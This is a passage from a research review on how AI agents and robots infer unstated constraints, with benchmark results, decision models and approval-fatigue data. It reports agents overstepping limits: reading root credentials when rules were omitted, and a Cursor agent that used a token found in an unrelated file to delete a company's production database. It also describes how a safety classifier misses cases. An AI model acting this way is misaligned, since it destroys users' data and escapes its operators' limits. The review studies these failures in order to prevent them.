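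| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

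When the constraints were left out of the instructions, agents finished the work as often as they did with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded because every run that finished had broken a constraint. For example, one agent asked to create a cloud storage bucket followed the rules in all three runs with full instructions, but read an account profile and the root credentials in all three runs where the rules were omitted.

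Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. When the constraints were missing, this raised the success rate from 0 to 3.2 percent. The gain was small because agents asked questions in only 4.9 percent of those runs, although the substituted results had an average success rate of 64.8 percent.

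If the agents had asked every time, the same estimate would be 76.5 percent. That figure is optimistic because it leaves out violations that came before the question and depends on the answer supplying everything the request left out, when a user who forgot about the laptop might forget it again.

### Why agents ask about goals more than rules

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three categories. Questions reverse that order only for goals, where estimated success after the replacement is 36.6 percent with a missing goal and 31.6 percent with an ambiguous one. A missing goal is hard to miss, and the agent asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs without one.

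A missing constraint leaves no obvious gap in the work. Agents rarely asked about it, and their estimated success was about 34 points lower than with an ambiguous constraint. An agent given an ambiguous rule against opening secret material at least knows that something is off limits, though agents didn't apply such rules consistently. With ambiguous constraints, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 43.3 percent of cases, but all three times in only 23.5 percent.

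Pu and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They built the LHAW benchmark by deleting details from well-specified tasks, and they also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrase could be harder for agents than a deletion, because agents made confident but wrong assumptions about it, whereas a deletion sometimes made the gap obvious. The results probably differ from AM-BENCH's because LHAW mostly removes details that the agent needs to do the job. Its constraints include thresholds and filters. Similarly, an agent told to list the top customers doesn't know whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.

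Agents can fill many of these gaps by asking questions. On 100 tasks that required choosing among software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version at least once in three attempts. It solved 47 percent of the versions with details deleted on its own, and 78 percent when it could question a simulated user, which it did in 73 percent of runs. Where the deleted detail was a constraint, being able to ask raised its success rate from 36.7 to 77.5 percent. But agents don't always ask when they can. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

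Agents sometimes filled the gap unaided. Of 233 shortened office tasks, they always succeeded on 15, had mixed results on 54 and always failed on 146. (The other 18 were the discarded "new tasks" mentioned earlier.) But Pu and colleagues had favoured removing details that seemed important and hard to guess, so these counts are weak evidence of how often agents recover obvious ones.

### Requirements an agent could have discovered

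*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on unstated requirements that an agent can discover by inspecting its environment. In one of its 205 scenarios, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the earphones is easy, but the phone is playing in stereo with the sound shifted to the right, so one listener would hear less than the other. The agent should check the audio settings, switch to mono and centre the balance. It then has to restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it.

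The request mentions none of this, and the agent can't ask the user anything, but it can read all the relevant settings. Other requirements are to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as deleting files that have no backup, or to protect privacy, such as by not forwarding internal comments on pricing to a vendor. One language model simulates the phone, and another checks the agent's actions and the final state against a list of criteria.

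GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every criterion in 48.3 percent of scenarios. It met 72.7 percent of individual criteria on average, which means many of its failures were partial. Claude Opus 4.5 met every criterion in 39.5 percent of scenarios, and the weakest model did so in 4.9 percent.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. A language model revised each draft scenario until another model failed it or the attempts ran out. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

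Such a filter can greatly lower scores. Suppose two models each fail 50 of 1,000 everyday requests, with no overlap. The filter keeps only the 100 requests that one of them fails, and each model passes 50 of those. Both models succeed 95 percent of the time in ordinary use but score 50 percent on the benchmark.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted without looking for it. Others switched on the main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Even an agent with good common sense can't infer anything from audio settings it never opens. Longer reasoning added only about 1.5 percentage points for two models and nothing for the others.

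Newer models would probably score higher, but progress on this kind of task hasn't been steady. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5 and 33.7 percent. Similarly, in AM-BENCH, which used models from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success of the five models with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions.

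### Guessing which object the user meant

A wrong guess matters more when the agent can change a live system. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench from 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how far the effects of a mistake would spread.

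The most precise versions name one object, while the vaguest may refer only to "the old one", which fits several. The vague versions therefore combine an ambiguous target with an unstated constraint to leave everything else alone. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

Among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8 to 67.8 percent crossed at least one of these boundaries, depending on the agent. Over all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. The paper's abstract presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the introduction and detailed results show that it covers only runs in which the agent acted. For example, Codex-5.1-mini in the Codex harness acted safely in 15.5 percent of all runs and overstepped in 32.6 percent. It therefore acted in 48.1 percent of runs and overstepped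 in about 68 percent of those.

The precision of the target mattered most. Among runs where the agent acted, the share with a safe result fell from 67.9 percent with the most precise targets to 8.6 percent with the vaguest. Unclear wording of the action lowered that share from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or production system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). Most people would take more care with a live system without being told to, so the agents seem to lack this default.

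Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the danger grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while danger alone doesn't. This fits the results from AM-BENCH, where agents asked about missing goals much more than about missing rules. The harness also matters, as Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness but 10.5 percent in OpenCode.

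The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of instructions, since three quarters of the versions do not fully identify the target. The agents also ran with confirmation prompts off, and several used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Ji and colleagues describe their figures as a stress test, not a prediction of how often incidents will happen when people review an agent's actions.

### The PocketOS deletion

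A real incident in 2026 resembled these tests. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

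Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo one. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

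Ji and colleagues interpret the incident as a case of underspecification, because the instruction didn't enforce the limit to staging. That is plausible, but the constraint wasn't entirely unstated, since PocketOS's founder says the project had explicit safety rules. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent later quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover storage volumes, so the agent would have had to extend it to a similar case.

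The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may not be what caused its behaviour, because a model can produce a plausible apology without insight into its earlier actions. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss whatever the agent inferred.

### Rules the agent could not have known

One objection to these scores is that an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it has no means of knowing, and this is a serious problem for AM-BENCH. In the complete version of one meeting-scheduling task, the agent is forbidden to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the description of one packet warns that the packet exposes credentials and isn't needed.

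The version with missing constraints drops both the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is therefore following the user's suggestion, and a conscientious new employee might well do the same.

Huang and colleagues' instructions for writing these versions also allow such invitations in other tasks, so the fall in compliance from 98.7 to 4.7 percent probably reflects both obedience to misleading requests and failure to infer rules. The result for ambiguous constraints has a similar weakness, because the tool descriptions in the meeting task present the forbidden material as part of the final submission.

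Sirdeshmukh and Wetter dealt with this objection when they built their scenarios. Two experts had to agree that an agent could discover each requirement and that users would generally share it. At least one leading model also had to pass each scenario, which showed that it was solvable. These checks make a failure better evidence of a weakness in the agent, although the authors and experts may still have expectations that other users don't share.

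Ji and colleagues based their tasks on security flaws, the known behaviour of tools and documented incidents, such as the software company GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017. These sources show that such mistakes happen, but not that an agent could have worked out which branch "the old one" meant. The scoring is fair mainly because the agent can stop or ask without being counted as crossing a boundary. An agent in AM-BENCH can also stop, but it has no reason to if nothing looks wrong.

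AM-BENCH's scores against hidden rules still give users a good reason to state their restrictions, since leaked credentials harm them just as much whether or not the agent could have known better. The benchmark is less useful as a test of common sense because it mixes rules any careful person would guess with rules only insiders know. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same requests to experienced people and scoring agents only on the constraints most of those people respected.

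### Would inferred defaults raise the scores?

The four benchmarks measure whether agents fill gaps on their own or, in LHAW, with a user's answers. None tests the approach from the preceding sections by inferring the missing constraints separately, adding them to the task and measuring the change.

AM-BENCH suggests that a method restoring everything in the complete version would raise success from 0 to 76.5 percent. But the complete version also has clearer tool descriptions and no invitation to open extra material, so adding the constraints to the request without those other changes might achieve less.

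The closest evidence comes from robotics, where robots succeeded in far more trials with constraints inferred by the CORE system than with plain obstacle avoidance. But hazards such as wet floors are easier to recognise than a company's rules about data.

A similar experiment with computer agents would be fairly simple. A separate model could read the request and the list of tools, list the constraints that probably apply, and attach them before the agent starts. The experiment would also need tasks in which a suspicious-looking tool is the right one to use. AM-BENCH's restricted tools are never necessary, so an agent that by default avoids opening anything called a "profile" or a "packet" could score well there and still fail to do legitimate work in a real office.

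## When is it safe to add a default without asking?

A robot that suspects an unstated constraint can add it, leave it out or ask the user. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to want the constraint and how much each mistake would cost. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the user wants the constraint.
- M is the loss if she wants it and the robot omits it.
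- W is the loss if she doesn't want it and the robot imposes it.
- q is the cost of a question that settles the matter.

The expected loss is (1 − p)W for adding the constraint, pM for omitting it and q for asking. In the table, a mistaken omission loses 100 points because it may ruin the laptop, and a question loses 1 point.

| Situation | p | W | Add | Omit | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
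| The detour takes a few seconds | 0.95 | 2 | 0.1 | 95 | 1 | Add |
| The detour makes the coffee late for an important guest | 0.95 | 50 | 2.5 | 95 | 1 | Ask |
| The detour is short, but the mug has a tight lid | 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 30 | 1 | Ask |

Adding a default is better than asking when p is greater than 1 − q/W. This threshold is 50 percent for the short detour and 98 percent for the detour that delays the guest's coffee. If W is smaller than q, the robot should never ask, because asking is worse than even a mistaken default. Omitting the default is better than asking only when p is below q/M, which is 1 percent here. Yet many current agents silently omit constraints that a request leaves out, because they seldom ask about them.

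If a delivery involves twenty independent defaults and each is right 98 percent of the time, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so about one delivery in three includes at least one mistaken constraint. If each wrong default loses 2 points (W = 2), the total expected loss is 0.8 points, and asking twenty questions would waste the user's time. With W = 50, the expected loss is 20 points, the same as the loss from asking about all twenty.

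Asking also makes more sense when the task repeats, because the robot loses points for a question only once but loses them for a mistaken default on every trip. In the table's first row, adding the constraint has an expected loss of 0.1 points per delivery, so asking is better if the robot will make the same trip more than ten times.

### Conditions for a silent default

Nobody can measure M and W exactly, so a designer needs conditions that are easier to check. One is that the default should only restrict what the robot does, and another is that the robot must have a safe way to comply. A default that only restricts the robot cannot make it break the stated task's own rules, which seems to keep W low. But a robot can also do harm by not acting. If it stops whenever a person comes within a metre, it could stop in a doorway during a fire and block the way out for as long as people crowd around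 it. Pulling over beside the door would be a safe way to comply.

The task should also stay achievable, which a planner can often check before the robot moves. But this check ignores whether the trip takes one minute or twenty. If the robot reaches the desk after the guest has left, it has satisfied F desk without helping the user. With a deadline in the formula, the check could rule out late arrivals, but the user probably left that out too.

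A mistaken default does less harm if the user can undo its result. Suppose an agent is tidying a shared folder and keeps every file it is unsure about. The user can delete the extra files later, but if one of them is a confidential report in a public folder, a stranger may copy it first. An agent also has to take into account whether an effect is permanent, and the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested showed little sign of doing so.

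A user can limit the damage from a default if she sees it in time to cancel it. Someone who orders coffee by phone won't see a notice on the robot's screen, so she may not learn that the robot added a detour until it arrives late.

Agreement between independent sources raises p, but the sources may all lack the same information. Colleagues' detours, the fact that the laptop is still dry, and a language model's general knowledge may all support keeping the mug away from the laptop. If a technician declared the laptop scrap this morning, all three are out of date.

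Finally, the people affected should not disagree about the norm. The model's p describes only what the user wants, but the default may harm other people. If half the office wants the robot to announce itself and the other half wants it to be silent, asking the user won't settle the dispute. Even agreement may not be enough, because a silent robot that everyone in the office prefers could still endanger a blind visitor who doesn't hear it coming.

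### Choosing what to ask

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that knows it may change some things and must leave others alone, but is unsure about the rest. It leaves the things it is unsure about alone until the user gives permission. In effect, the robot assumes by default that it may not make any change the user hasn't mentioned.

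In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and slower ones require it to open a door and perhaps move one of two boxes. The robot first discards questions whose answers couldn't change its plan. For example, it doesn't ask about a third box if the best plan would leave that box alone whatever the user said about everything else. Active inverse reward design instead chooses questions by how much they reveal about the true objective.

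The robot may ask one question about a limited number of things. It scores each possible question Q by its worst-case regret:

regret(Q) = max over Q′ and c of [V(Q′, c) − V(Q, c)]

Here Q′ is another question of the same size, c is the set of things the user would allow the robot to change, and V is the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow after hearing the answer. The robot asks the question with the lowest worst-case regret.

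Suppose the known safe route takes 9 steps, a route over a carpet takes 4 and a route past a movable box takes 7. The robot may ask about either the carpet or the box:

- **The carpet.** In the worst case, the carpet is off limits but the box isn't. The robot walks 9 steps when the other question would have led to 7, so its regret is 2.
- **The box.** In the worst case, the box is off limits but the carpet isn't. The robot walks 9 steps when it could have walked 4, so its regret is 5.

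The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. This regret compares questions with one another, so a low value doesn't mean the final plan is good. If the user forbids both changes, neither question helps, and the regret is zero even though the robot takes the 9-step route.

The method also ignores how likely each answer is. A robot that could save many steps by carrying coffee over a laptop might use its only question to ask for permission, although nearly everyone would refuse. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that includes these probabilities and found that questions rarely help when the user will almost certainly say no.

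In 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, the main method always found a question with the lowest worst-case regret. A greedy method that needs less computation often did as well when the question covered only a few carpets. The main method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten carpets that mattered.

In another variation, the robot may open a door if it closes it again afterwards. The greedy method uses its whole question on the door, asking whether the robot may open it and whether the door may stay open. The exact method asks about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step. This fits the simple model, in which it isn't worth asking about a restriction that is easy to follow. But closing a door doesn't always undo the effect of opening it. Zhang and colleagues mention that a cat might escape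 through an open door.

All this assumes that the robot already has one safe plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop that assumption and let the robot ask about one thing at a time. It stops when it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and in the second case it tells the user. This version does use probabilities, and the best question to ask isn't always the one most likely to get a yes.

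Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. Both pass over a laptop, but one also crosses a carpet and the other also goes close behind a chair. The chance that the user allows the robot to pass over the laptop is 50 percent, and the chance is 60 percent for each of the others. If the robot asks about the laptop first, a refusal rules out both routes, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it asks about the carpet first because a yes is more likely there, it needs 2.24.

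The 2020 paper also requires the robot to reach its goal, since a robot that never moves would otherwise count as safe. The robot could still stop for a long time in a doorway on the way. It may change its own position freely, so the blocked exit counts as a side effect only if someone has put it on the list. Both papers take this list as given. If the list has no entry for "mug above the laptop", the robot will neither avoid the laptop nor ask about it.

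### Asking when several options remain plausible

A robot can use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide when to ask. The method turns a model's rough confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

The robot needs a calibration set, a collection of commands with known right answers. For each command, it calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong. With D commands and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (D + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. For 19 commands and an error rate of 10 percent, this is the 18th smallest score.

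Suppose this score is 0.7. For a new command, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.55 to desk A, 0.35 to desk B and 0.10 to the windowsill, both desks remain and the robot asks. If desk A gets 0.80, only desk A remains and the robot goes there without asking.

The guarantee holds on average over new commands, and only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It doesn't require accurate confidence scores, but inaccurate scores tend to leave more options in the set, which leads to more questions.

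KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with language models, has the model propose several next actions. The robot asks for help unless exactly one action remains after filtering. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) repeated KnowNo's test on 300 fairly simple tasks. The robot asked for help in 80 percent of them and had a success rate of 79 percent.

Ivanova and colleagues then built a harder benchmark with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In one pair, the first task tells the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the second just says "a mug". The room has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. A good robot should ask about personal preferences like this one, but not about common knowledge. For example, they think it should wash the vegetables for a salad without asking, and a user who prefers them unwashed should say so. They are more tolerant of obvious questions about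 safety because mistakes there are more serious.

KnowNo and two other conformal methods did badly on these tasks. They typically either always asked for clarification or never did, whatever kind of gap the instruction had. Simply having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually identified the user's intent better. One likely reason is that the models were far too confident in their first choice. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so newer models might do better. The result still shows that a statistical guarantee doesn't ensure sensible questions, since a robot that always asks can meet almost any accuracy target.

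*ConformalNL2LTL* uses the method to translate commands into LTL. The system, by Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), builds a formula one piece at a time, where a piece may be an operator such as F or a proposition such as *desk*. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o proposes the next piece ten times, and the share of proposals for each piece serves as its confidence.
2. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely pieces. If one piece remains, the system adds it to the formula.
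3. If several remain, DeepSeek v3 goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the pieces that both models support.
4. If there are still several, the user chooses. If the right piece isn't among them, she stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

Each piece depends on the earlier ones, so the system can't calibrate the steps separately. Instead, it scores each calibration command as a whole, using the lowest confidence that either model gave to a correct piece. In tests on delivery commands with a target of 99 percent, 99.2 percent of the translations were correct, and 4 percent of the formulas needed the user's help, compared with 36.5 percent without the second model. The permitted error rate has to cover cases where both models choose the same wrong piece, and cases where the first model is confident but wrong, because the system then doesn't consult the second.

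The guarantee also depends on whose interpretation counts as correct. In one test command, a robot must avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" delivering something. Sundarsingh and colleagues allow the delivery to start before the robot reaches the street, but accept that others might read the command differently. If the people who provide the calibration answers read commands differently than the eventual users do, the guarantee may fail.

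### A constraint missing from every option

None of these guarantees covers the laptop case. Sundarsingh and colleagues count a formula as correct if it is equivalent to the words of the command, so a perfectly calibrated system would return F desk without asking.

Adding the unstated constraints to the correct formulas in the calibration data wouldn't solve this. Whenever the models failed to propose G not laptop, the correct formula would have a confidence of zero, and the command would get the worst possible score of 1. If this happened in much more than 1 percent of calibration commands, a 99 percent target would push the threshold to 1, and the system would have to treat every possible formula as plausible. Its designers would learn that they can't rely on the models' proposals, but not which constraint is missing.

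The same applies to other systems that choose among listed options. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a robot that is unsure how to do one part of a task first looks for another part it could do instead, and asks the user only if there is none. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot to find out which cup a user means in as few questions as possible. Either robot could ask about the laptop only if "go around the laptop" were already among its options.

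### When an omission means nothing

A default also depends on who is speaking. Linguists call an inference from context cancelable because the listener can withdraw it, like a default in logic, without rejecting the literal meaning of the words. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether language models stop making such inferences when the inferences repeatedly turn out to be wrong for a particular speaker.

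The model builds structures from coloured blocks for two simulated speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks" after a request for three blue ones. The natural default is to repeat the colour or number of the previous structure. This is always right for Pia but only 4 times out of 12 for Lisa, although everything Lisa does state is reliable. After each attempt, the model is shown the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how the two speakers differ.

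When the models rated their certainty on a four-point scale, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated the two almost the same. All three remained certain about complete instructions from either speaker. At least two of the models had therefore learned to be less certain of the default when Lisa left something out, while remaining certain about what she did say.

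In a second experiment, the models could ask for the missing detail. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. In terms of the simple model, W is 20 and q is 5, so asking raises the expected score if the default is less than 75 percent likely to be right. A good builder should learn not to ask Pia anything and to ask Lisa about every gap. On Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, a builder that always asked would earn 60 points, while one that always followed the default would lose a net 40.

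| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

No model came close to this strategy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, although its certainty ratings had differed the most between the two speakers. Gemini asked about nearly every gap and wasted almost 60 points on Pia. In an earlier experiment with people, half the participants asked at least one question, even though nobody answered them. They asked on 37.1 percent of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5 percent with the pragmatic one.

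The models date from 2025, and the task is artificial. Bila and colleagues also tell the models the exact penalty for asking a question, which no office worker does. Even so, the result suggests that designers who plan to use a model's stated confidence to decide when a robot asks should check that the robot's behaviour changes with that confidence.

### When users stop reading the questions

Asking the user before adding a default only helps if the user reads the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and that people stop paying attention after clicking "approve" too often.

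By August 2026, the approval rate was 97 percent, but a high rate could just mean that most requests are harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that month. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own code, but that doesn't explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

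The wording of a question matters if people may approve it without reading it. In the case with p = 0.95 and W = 50, suppose the user says yes to everything. If the robot asks, "May I carry the mug over the laptop?", her yes removes the constraint, and the expected loss is 1 + 95 = 96 points. If it asks, "Shall I keep the mug away from the laptop?", her yes imposes the constraint, and the expected loss is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 points. The second wording is far safer, but it is still worse than adding the default silently, because asking took time and her automatic yes gave the robot no information.

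Anthropic replaced most of the requests with a classifier, a language model that checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. In effect, the classifier adds defaults to the user's instructions. For example, if a user says to clean up old branches, it should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because she may have meant only those on her own machine and the deletion is permanent.

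A wrongful block usually leads to one retry, since the agent can look for another way to do the job. This keeps W low. The user takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A faster, stricter version missed 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions.

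In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in a good result. Clearly dangerous commands are also probably easier to catch than subtle mistakes about what a user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Silent defaults and announced ones

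Between adding a default silently and asking about it, a robot can add the default and tell the user. It might say, "I'm going around the laptop, so I'll be a minute longer", and set off without waiting for a reply. Let n be the cost of reading the notice, d the probability that she reads it and cancels an unwanted default in time, and c the cost of cancelling. The expected loss is then

n + (1 − p)[(1 − d)W + dc]

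The table uses p = 0.95, n = 0.1 and c = 1. It compares a careful reader, who catches 80 percent of unwanted defaults, with one who catches 13.6 percent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

| W | Silent default | Notice, careful reader | Notice, careless reader | Question that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.27 | 1 |

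For the short detour, the burden of even a brief notice outweighs its benefit. When a mistaken default would have serious consequences, a notice is the best option for a careful reader but little better than saying nothing for a careless one. Asking the careless reader a question looks better, but only if she pays more attention to it than she would to a notice.

The way a robot presents its defaults may affect how closely people read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, but only 3 percent of requests to approve single actions. People may disagree with plans more often, so this doesn't prove that they read them more carefully. Still, it suggests listing the few defaults that would do serious harm if wrong in one plan before the robot starts, instead of announcing all twenty defaults one at a time as it works.

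The robot should also be careful about how it interprets silence. If it was 95 percent sure the user wanted the detour, it can be 99 percent sure when a careful reader doesn't cancel, but less than 96 percent sure when the user reads like the testers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier made a related mistake. It detected the danger, but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to an action the user had never mentioned.
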